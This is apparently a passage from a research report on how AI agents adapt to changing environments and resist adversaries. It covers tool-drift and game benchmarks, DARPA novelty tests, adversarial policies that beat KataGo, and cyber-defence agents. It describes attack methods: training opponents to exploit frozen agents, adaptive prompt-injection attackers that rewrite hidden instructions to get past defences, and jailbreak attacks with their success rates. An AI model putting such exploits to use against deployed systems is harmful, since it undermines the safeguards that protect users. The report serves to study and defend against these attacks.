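In the second to fifth tasks of each episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 23.7 actions beyond the five that a task needs, and Sonnet 5 took 31.9. These are 5.6 and 7.5 times as many extra actions as tracing requires. The comparison is a little unfair because it assumes that the agent has tried all 28 tools by the end of the first task. On average, the two models had used only 21 and 22 by then, so they were still discovering tools later. A fairer comparison subtracts the extra actions each model took on the same tasks without drift. This leaves about 19 for Gemini and 21 for Sonnet, which is still more than four times as many as tracing requires.

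In a second test, Toh and colleagues looked directly for the method. They measured how often a model called the next label in the chain within three actions of finding that a label had moved. Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, and picking at random among the labels it knew would have given 10.8%. Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, against 10.6% for random picking. Sonnet's difference is probably real, but it is too small to save many calls.

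Giving the models more computation for reasoning helped them finish more episodes but did not help them find the shortcut. Between the lowest and highest settings, Sonnet 5's completion rate under drift rose from 60% to 100%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 10% to 90%. Sonnet followed the chain equally often at both settings. It finished more episodes because it wasted fewer calls on labels it had already tried.

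Real software updates don't move names around in a loop. They add tools, remove others and change what the rest do, and tracing can't find a tool that no longer exists, so I think cycle tracing has limited value as a practical skill. The missed shortcut is still informative, because the same kind of shuffle happened four times in every episode and the agents generally did not learn to exploit it.

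Toh and colleagues also gave four of the models a written memory with two tables, one for what each label seemed to do and one for the steps that had solved earlier tasks. The software showed the model both tables at every step, and the model could edit them. With all three complications, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate rose from 20% to 50% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 25% to 30%, while the other two models stayed at zero. Under drift, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated fewer calls with the memory, but it still followed the chain about as often as expected by chance.

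Written notes can also go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated labels slightly more often with the memory than without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled this well in one run. It suspected that the labels had moved again and deleted its notes about the tools but kept those about the task.

### Games that change while their rules stay the same

An agent that meets a changed environment has to work out which parts of its experience still apply. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 20 text games designed for the benchmark, so that no model could have read about them. Some of the hidden rules contradict common sense. In one game, a player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help. Agents play each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest, and can use what happened in earlier rounds, but they are not retrained between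 rounds.

Ten of the games are identical in every round. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change from round to round but the underlying rule does not. To measure the effect of these changes, Li and colleagues also made a fixed version of each changing game and had agents play both versions for ten rounds. They measured the learning slope, the average gain in score per round, using scores rescaled to make the games comparable.

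Each agent in this test combines a model with a harness, the software that shows the model its surroundings, stores its records and carries out its actions. Seven models used the same harness, OpenCode. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models.

| Agent | Learning slope, same game each round | Learning slope, changing game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
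| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Claude Sonnet 5 learned fastest when the game stayed the same but lost more than half of that speed when the game changed, while Claude Opus 5 lost only about 14%. How fast an agent learns in a fixed environment is therefore a poor guide to how well it will transfer what it learns. Sonnet 5 did complete every drift episode in ScrambleToolBench, but repeated searching was enough there.

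Small differences in the table probably mean little, because Li and colleagues required only three trials per game. Two of the agents learned slightly faster when the game changed, which is hard to explain except as noise. The drops of about two points for Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash are more convincing.

Judging from the game logs, the difference seems to come from how agents use what they learned earlier. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some weaker agents remembered only what had worked. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, for example, an agent may keep picking the same position on the menu after the menu has changed.

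Li and colleagues also compared ways of storing experience. With Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, keeping the full record of earlier rounds worked better overall than having the model condense them into lessons. Lessons can be too broad. In a gem-making game, after a single combination of ingredients failed, one agent wrote itself a rule against many combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked. With Opus 5, however, two of the methods that condensed experience scored higher than the full record.

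To compare agents with people, Li and colleagues had between 21 and 30 college students play each game. Averaged across the games, the best student's peak score was 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode. But using only the best of 20 or 30 people favors the humans, and the top five students averaged 75.1, slightly below both models.

How people played may matter more for military use than their scores. In the games that stayed the same, the top three students varied their actions more from one round to the next than the agents did. After a bad round, the students set a new personal best in the next 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. In these games, unlike in the two-corridor example, an agent loses nothing by being predictable, because nobody is studying it.

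### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The harness makes an even bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. Agents must explore unfamiliar games, infer the rules and the goal, and plan their actions, all without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

Leading models scored close to zero on it in the spring of 2026. In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the usual practice of having agents pursue a goal before they understand their surroundings. In their method, the agent explores and writes down where things are and what each action does before starting the task. With this method, leading models beat their near-zero scores in 22 of the 25 games tested, though scores that low are easy to beat.

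Their results on household tasks in a text-based simulator are better evidence of how well the method works. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, completed 22% of these tasks in the usual way and 46% when it explored first, with the same total number of steps. The method depends on having time to look around before anything important happens. DARPA's TIAMAT contest gives teams an hour for this, but an enemy would have good reason not to allow them that time.

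Results changed in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

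Measuring progress requires comparing scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

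The higher figure, 99.9%, may be the better guide to what a well-equipped user could get from the model in games like these, because someone who deploys an agent will normally pick the harness that suits it best. OpenAI used this figure in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, which claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

OpenAI had already made the case for a better harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings retain the model's reasoning and compress long conversations. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. TNW found even clearer evidence that the harness matters. With its reasoning setting switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than in the Standard harness with reasoning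 at its maximum.

Much of an agent's apparent ability to adapt can therefore come from the software that manages its memory. Anyone assessing a military or cyber agent would have to test the whole system and retest it after any change to the harness.

Astra also seems to have solved the games differently from the models in ScrambleToolBench. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, kept track of them in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This approach is much closer to cycle tracing than to exhaustive search. However, Astra was not one of the 15 models Toh and colleagues tested, so we don't know whether it would find cycle tracing.

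IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site, included even newer models by the end of November 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. None of these three appears in the ScrambleToolBench or Learn2Play results. Given how much ARC-AGI-3 scores rose within a few months, it would be a mistake to treat the failures in ScrambleToolBench as a limit on what current agents can do.

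### SAIL-ON's unannounced changes

DARPA funded experiments of this kind well before LLM agents became common. Its SAIL-ON programme was designed with troops' encounters with the unexpected in mind, and a working group in the programme sorted novelties into eight levels. The examples below come from Chadwick and colleagues, who applied the levels to Scenario Zero, their simulated air strike.

| Level | What is new | Example in Scenario Zero |
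|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals of their own | A civilian town stands near the target |
| 2. Agents | Other actors or their capabilities | The ammunition store has an armed defender |
| 3. Actions | What another actor can do | A launcher becomes mobile |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | A sensor breaks and sends the jet no data |
| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things at once | A launcher moves towards the jet |
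| 6. Rules | Constraints on everyone | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
| 7. Goals | What another actor wants | A launcher's crew stop guarding the store and hunt the jet |
| 8. Events | Changes that no actor directly causes | An enemy fighter appears in mid-mission |

The levels describe increasingly complex changes, but Chadwick and colleagues note that a higher level isn't necessarily harder to detect or handle. At several levels, an opponent can gain new abilities or goals, but the tester, not the opponent, decides on these changes.

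SAIL-ON's most useful contribution was a way to test agents in situations that were new to both the agents and their developers. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, the simulator that the programme used for Monopoly. One team builds the agent, and a separate team chooses the novelties and adds them to the game. The agent has to respond during play, without stopping to retrain.

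The simulator supports hundreds of novelties, and even those that look minor can matter a lot. In ordinary Monopoly, a player must own every property of one colour before building on any of them. On the US board, the two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, are the only blue ones. If Boardwalk turns lime green, each becomes its own colour group, so a player who buys either can build on it at once. Other novelties add dice or scramble the order of the spaces.

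Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, built the strongest Monopoly agent in one of the programme's evaluations. The agent looks only one move ahead and scores each possible position by adding up the value of its properties, the rent it expects to gain or lose in the short term, the rent it expects to gain or lose over a longer period, and the benefit of completing a colour group. It takes rents, prices and dice probabilities from the current game, so its valuations change when a rent changes. It also keeps updating its estimate of how often each number comes up on the dice, in case they are biased.

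Independent evaluators tested the agent in trials of 100 games against three opponents they had programmed. They introduced one novelty at some point in each trial and kept it for the remaining games. The novelties were new classes of things or actions, changed attributes such as rents, and changed representations such as a rearranged board. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm beforehand.

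| Novelty | Agent detected it | Agent won | Best rival team won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New class, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| New class, medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
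| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

Detecting a change and coping with it were quite different abilities. The agent detected hard changes to the board's representation in only 32% of trials but won 82% of its games after them. It detected hard new classes more often, in 48% of trials, but won only 29% of games, barely more than the 25% expected for each of four equal players.

The formula may explain the difference. A changed rent or a rearranged board alters numbers that the formula already uses, so the agent can adjust without reporting anything unusual, but the formula may have no way to represent a new kind of property or action. Tests with these new kinds were also the only ones in which a rival team won more often, though no rival detected the changes in more than 24% of trials. Commanders who want an agent to warn them of new enemy weapons and also keep fighting would have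 to test the two abilities separately.

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a later SAIL-ON-style test, made it harder to win by ignoring the change. It used the video game Angry Birds, in which players launch birds from a slingshot at pigs protected by structures. It included novelties from all eight levels, and each task was designed so that the agent's old solution would fail. People did far better than the 11 agents tested, and the agents that adapted usually took longer. Those agents were rule-based programs and learning systems of their time, so the result is weak evidence about the LLM agents of 2026.

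The Monopoly results also depend on the agent's opponents. The agent won 76% of ordinary games and 94% of games after medium attribute changes, most likely because its programmed opponents handled the changes even worse than it did. The evaluators also had two copies of the agent play against each other and a programmed opponent. The copies won 41% and 39% of the games, so the agent's win rate fell by almost half when one opponent played as well as it did.

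## Experiments with an opponent in the environment

Researchers can train an opponent solely to defeat a particular AI agent, and that opponent often wins despite being a very poor player. They call its way of playing an adversarial policy. Training an adversarial policy gives a direct estimate of opponent loss, but the estimate is only a lower bound because a better attacker might do more damage.

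### Training an opponent to beat one agent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, developed the method on simulated robots. It has three steps:

1. Freeze the agent under attack, known as the victim, so that its policy no longer changes.
2. Train an opponent against it by trial and error, with a reward only for winning.
3. Find out whether the opponent is strong or merely exploits a flaw, for example by changing what the victim can see or by giving the opponent someone else to play.

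Freezing the victim makes the attacker's task much easier. In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. Once the victim's policy π is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

P(s′ | s, a) = average of P(s′ | s, a, v), where the victim's action v comes from π(v|s)

Here a is the attacker's action. This is an ordinary one-player learning problem, and standard algorithms can solve it.

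The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. The attackers needed 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the trained attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86%. The attacker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

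Gleave and colleagues then hid the attacker's position from the runner, which always saw a typical starting position instead. The blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time but did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games. The attacker's earlier wins had therefore depended on the runner seeing its position.

The researchers also tested whether any strange behaviour would confuse the runner, using a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp. Both were unlike anything in the runner's training, but they won less than 1% of the time. The runner could cope with unfamiliar behaviour that nobody had chosen to make it fail. The result was less clear in a penalty shootout, where the random and limp goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games.

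Attackers did worse when they had less control over what the victim saw. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, where a player that falls over loses, one attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims, kneeling worked less well than ordinary play. Attacks were also much weaker between four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for humanoids.

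One defence is to train the victim against its attacker. In the runner game, this cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, the new attacker won at least as often as the first one had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

### The attacks on KataGo

Simulated runners are clumsy compared with people, so their weaknesses might disappear as agents improve. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, players take turns placing stones, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and score points for territory.

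Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, and training it took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. They then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, and the rule barely affected KataGo's strength.

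A new attacker, trained the same way against the protected version, found a different weakness. This "cyclic" attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training the cyclic attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

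KataGo lost less often when it looked further ahead, but the attacker still won most games. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already far stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the attacker. A rating based on games against normal opponents cannot reveal such a weakness. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before, although Go players had used KataGo since 2019.

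People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned it from the attacker's game records and used it without help from a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

### Three attempts to defend it

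KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and its win rate recovered to 47% with a slightly different form of the same attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of these others alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original network's design was causing the problem.

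| Defence | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
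| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones in a position where the rules forbade it from taking stones back. Most of the other attacks were new versions of the cyclic one. Their rings of stones differed in size and contents, but people found them no harder to handle. KataGo had many examples to learn from, yet it lost partly because it could not apply what it had learned to the new versions.

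The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the newly trained attacker rarely won when KataGo searched deeply, and its progress had stalled. Over those rounds, finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. An army might accept a defence like this if its enemy had little time or computing power, but should not expect it to survive a long campaign against a well-funded enemy.

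### What newer work adds

The same pattern has since appeared outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training the software against the attacker cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

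LLM agents face prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that the agents read, such as an email or a web page. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents an automated attacker that keeps rewriting its hidden instructions until they get past the defence in use. If the defenders train their detector on those examples, the attacker starts again. The strongest defences in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the inputs to an agent's tools may come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, an agent might be able to send money only to an account number that its user has typed in.

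The blinded runner and the ban on early passing both worked by taking away something the attacker needed. Such defences do not require a complete list of attacks, but they can make an agent less capable. The blinded runner lost more often to ordinary blockers, and a drone that ignored everything an enemy could influence would ignore most of a battlefield.

*AutoDojo* reports single estimates without confidence intervals, on the grounds that one success is enough to show what an adaptive attacker can do. This is reasonable for testing whether a system can be broken, but someone deciding whether to deploy it also needs to know how often attacks succeed and what resources they require.

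Training an attacker and a defender together can make the defender harder to attack. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) applies this to chatbots, where the attacker looks for prompts that elicit harmful answers. In one of the two models, the success rates of two attacks, PAIR and TAP, fell from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. Both attacks use prompts that people can read, the kind the defence was mainly designed to resist. A third attack, GCG, still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%, and a rival defence did slightly better against it.

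The attacker in such training can also be too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, notes that if the attacker's reward is the opposite of the robot's, the attacker may not keep improving, and the robot may learn to resist only a weak attacker. The paper proposes giving the attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures.

For drones, Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, argue that training against a fixed type of disturbance prepares an agent poorly for new ones. They train several policies, each with an adversary that controls a different share of the drone's actions:

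action = (1 − α) × agent's choice + α × adversary's choice

In flight, the drone's software switches between policies based on how well each has recently performed. In simulations with manipulated sensor data, this drone flew shorter paths and avoided more conflicts than drones with standard robust policies.

The switching rule is adaptive, so an enemy could study it, just as it could study the rule of changing corridor after every loss. The switching rule chooses partly at random, which makes it harder to predict, but an enemy who can influence which policies appear to work can still influence the choice. Simulated attacks on the drone's sensors do not test for this kind of influence.

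### Adversaries that design environments

An adversary can also prepare an agent for changes that are not directed at it. The adversary builds the environments where the agent practises instead of playing against it. It might place the walls of a maze, and the agent then tries to find the way out.

The simplest approach is to reward the adversary more when the agent does worse. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports that this worst-case adversary tends to build mazes with no route to the goal. An agent learns by finding out which actions bring more reward than others, so it can't learn from a maze where every action brings zero. The invented 80 km missile in Scenario Zero caused a similar problem, because it made aborting every mission look like the best policy.

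Placing the walls at random avoids this but rarely produces anything like a real maze. Dennis and colleagues propose a third method, PAIRED, which adds a second agent. They call the agent in training the protagonist and the second one the antagonist. Both attempt the same maze, and the adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

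Agents score more for reaching the goal quickly. If the goal is unreachable, the protagonist and the antagonist both score zero and the adversary earns nothing. The adversary therefore has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist cannot. The invented scores below illustrate this.

| Environment | Protagonist's score | Antagonist's score | Worst-case adversary's reward | PAIRED adversary's reward |
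|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long maze | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case adversary earns the same reward from the long maze as from the solid wall, but only the wall will keep earning that reward once the protagonist begins to learn. The PAIRED adversary earns the most from the short maze. When the protagonist masters that maze, the reward disappears and the adversary has to build something harder. The protagonist therefore gets a series of problems slightly beyond its current ability, without anyone designing a curriculum.

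Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people, without further training. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with the worst-case adversary and none for those trained on random layouts. In another called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. Each figure comes from 50 trials across five training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

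Training against a worst-case adversary also worked badly in a test with a simulated hopping robot. Once Dennis and colleagues let the adversary push as hard as the robot could, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The robot trained with PAIRED kept learning and later coped better with unfamiliar weights and levels of friction.

They also prove that an agent with the lowest possible worst-case regret succeeds in every solvable environment, provided that some policy can do so and that the gap between success and failure is large enough. PAIRED only approximates regret, because it compares the agent with the antagonist rather than with a perfect agent. It therefore treats a maze that neither the agent nor the antagonist can solve as impossible, even if a route exists.

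Regret is a good guide for training, but a real enemy doesn't care about it and would willingly create a mission that nobody could win. PAIRED's adversary also sets up the maze before the run, while a real enemy can change the environment during the mission. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) covers a method called MAESTRO, which narrows the gap by choosing environments and opponents together in two-player games. It also covers MADRID, which doesn't need to train an opponent to search for situations in which an agent fails.

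### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

PAIRED suggests that training against an adversary can help an agent cope with ordinary change, but studies of image classifiers are less encouraging. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) examines what happens when classifiers rely on clues that only happen to accompany the right answer. For example, a classifier might recognise boats partly by the water around them and then fail on a boat in a car park.

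They found that training classifiers against small, deliberate changes to images can make them rely more on misleading clues. This happens when the training limits the total size of the change. When it limits the change to each pixel instead, the effect appears only if the misleading clues are larger in scale than the real ones. The classifier can then become harder to attack but worse at handling natural shifts in which the misleading clues no longer predict the right label.

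A likely reason is that an attacker who can make only limited changes finds it harder to alter an answer that depends on many clues than one that depends on a few. Water in the background, for example, is useful extra evidence for identifying a boat, but only while the boat is on the water. Moayeri and colleagues also found the reverse effect, that misleading clues in the training data can improve resistance to attack as long as they still hold in the test images.

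Resistance to attack can also reduce performance in ordinary conditions. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) cites earlier evidence of this cost, along with an argument that extra unlabelled data can reduce it. Two of the defences above show how much it can vary:

| System | Original attacker's success, before and after defence | Performance without an attacker |
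|---|---|---|
| Simulated runner, trained against both kinds of blocker | 87% → about 10% | Loses 57% of games to the ordinary blocker, up from 48% |
| Quantum error-correction software | 91.2% → 16.2% | Accuracy falls from about 96% to 94.5% |

When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the attacker alone, it largely lost its ability to deal with an ordinary blocker. Training it against both reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

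Tseng and colleagues point out that playing well and resisting attack do not fundamentally conflict in Go, since a perfect player would do both. KataGo's weakness reflects what it failed to learn. The conflict is more serious when an agent must decide which evidence to trust, because evidence that is useful in peacetime may be easy for an enemy to fake.

The large benchmark by Chen and colleagues compares training with and without an adversary on simulated control tasks. Domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator without an adversary, did best against changes in physics and delays. A method that trains against an adversary who corrupts the agent's observations did best when observations or actions changed. The two methods build on different learning algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversary.

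Robust methods outperformed standard ones by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances but by 5.1 under the strongest. When several changes occurred together, the adversarially trained method's score fell to less than half its normal level.

*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) treats both attacks and ordinary changes as distribution shift. It recommends tracking results over time, which is useful advice for any long deployment. In its hypothetical example, three agents have the same average score, but the one that starts highest ends lowest. In its observational tests on Atari games, however, chance decides when an attack occurs, so these tests, like the scheduled novelties in Scenario Zero, cannot measure opponent loss.

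### How much access the attackers had

These experiments gave attackers better access to their target than most enemies would have. Gleave and colleagues' attackers could play a frozen victim as often as they liked. Wang and colleagues' attacker could also run KataGo's neural network on any position while choosing its own moves, although it could not see the network's internal values. An air-defence crew that met a drone a few times a month would have no comparable access.

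Attacks on teams of agents can require even more access. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier method for assuming that the attacker controls a member of the victim's team, which would require a spy or a successful hack. The paper's own attack works through neutral agents, which belong to neither side. It also reports that a team often fails if one member acts at random, so some of the damage in experiments where the attacker controls a teammate may come from losing that teammate rather than from a clever attack.

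An attacker can often get a copy of the agent. Anyone can download an open-source agent or buy a commercial one, and soldiers sometimes capture enemy equipment intact. Gleave and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then freeze it to prevent new faults, which gives the attacker a fixed target.

An attack can work even if the copy used to develop it is inexact. Without further training, the cyclic attacker beat two other strong Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and had never practised against either program. People who understood the strategy did much better and used it to beat several other programs. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one.

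Go makes this kind of attack unusually easy, because the attacker's practice games follow the same rules as the real ones. Someone who captured a drone would still need a realistic simulation of its sensors, the weather and the terrain to practise against it millions of times. The gap between simulation and reality would then hurt the attacker as well. That gap protects software agents much less, because an attacker with a copy of one can run it on his own computers, in conditions close to those of real use. The objection about access is therefore stronger for weapons than for agents that work on networks.

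Defenders could also update a system while attackers are still learning to exploit it, as Tseng and colleagues suggest. These updates would make a captured copy go out of date, but they conflict with the practice of testing a policy and then freezing it. Each update could introduce new faults, so the defenders would have to keep testing the agent for as long as they used it.

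## Agents that defend simulated networks

In autonomous cyber defence, researchers train software agents to respond to intrusions without waiting for a human. They have made progress with agents that can defend networks not seen in training, but have done much less to test these agents against attackers who change their methods.

### How a defender learns

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, draw on a workshop with 25 experts from universities, companies and governments to describe how defensive agents are usually trained. In a simulated network, a "red" agent attacks while a "blue" agent learns to defend through reinforcement learning. Some simulators also include "green" agents that imitate ordinary users. The blue agent might observe one bit per machine, showing whether a compromise has been detected there, and its actions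 might include scanning a machine or restoring it to a clean state.

The red agent usually follows a fixed strategy written by researchers, so the blue agent can treat it as part of the environment. Gleave and colleagues' attackers did the same with their victims, whose policies were also fixed.

The reward determines what the agent learns to care about. In an example from Hicks and colleagues, the agent loses 2 points when a machine is compromised and 1 point for restoring a machine, and gains 0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose that the 2-point penalty applies at every step and that an infected machine would otherwise stay infected for k steps. If p is the probability that the machine is infected, restoring it pays off when

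2kp > 1 + 0.1

With k = 5, the agent should restore any machine that has more than an 11% chance of being infected. If the engineers raised the restoration penalty from 1 point to 2, the threshold would almost double, to 21%.

### The CAGE challenges and their military sponsors

Many researchers test their defensive agents on the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges, a series of public competitions. The competitions come from The Technical Cooperation Programme, a collaboration between the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (Dudman and Bull, 2025, *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*).

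The most widely used version, CAGE 2, has 13 machines in three sections. An attacker starts among the users' machines and has to pass through the company's servers to reach an important operational server. One scripted attacker, B-line, follows the shortest route, which it is given in advance. The other, Meander, explores each section before moving to the next. Scores are negative, so the best defenders score closest to zero.

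CAGE 4, from 2024, is more realistic. Five agents each defend part of a larger network, and none of them can see the other parts. The intrusion alarms sometimes go off when there is no attack and sometimes miss a real one. Different parts of the network matter more at different phases of a simulated mission.

Militaries are directly interested in these agents. Dudman and Bull report that in 2024 DARPA, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and Canada's Department of National Defence formalised a collaboration on AI and cybersecurity. The collaboration builds on defence-funded research whose stated goal is fully autonomous cyber defence, with faster responses and less need for people. Dstl also funds the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme.

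### Why an extra laptop can break a policy

In CAGE 2, the agent's observation is a list of 52 numbers, four for each machine, and it chooses among 145 actions, according to Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. A standard neural network begins by multiplying the observation by a table of learned weights:

h = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of 52 numbers, W is a table with 52 columns, b is a list of learned constants and σ is a simple non-linear function. If someone connects a fourteenth machine, x has 56 numbers and can't be multiplied by W. The output has the same problem, because most actions apply to a particular machine and no output represents an action on the new one.

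Leaving spare places in the list helps little, because the agent's weights also depend on the order of the machines. If a laptop takes the place that a server had during training, the agent treats the laptop as the server. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) measured the effect in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* by shuffling the order of the machines in CAGE 2 without changing the network itself. The score of a leading agent from Cardiff University fell from −13 to −699 against B-line and from −16 to −521 against Meander.

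A human administrator would hardly notice such a change, which is like sorting a spreadsheet by a different column. But the agent now faces a scrambled environment and has no way to find out where anything moved.

In all the remedies, the agent applies one set of weights to every machine and then combines the results in a way that does not depend on the number or order of the machines.

### Defending networks of a new size or layout

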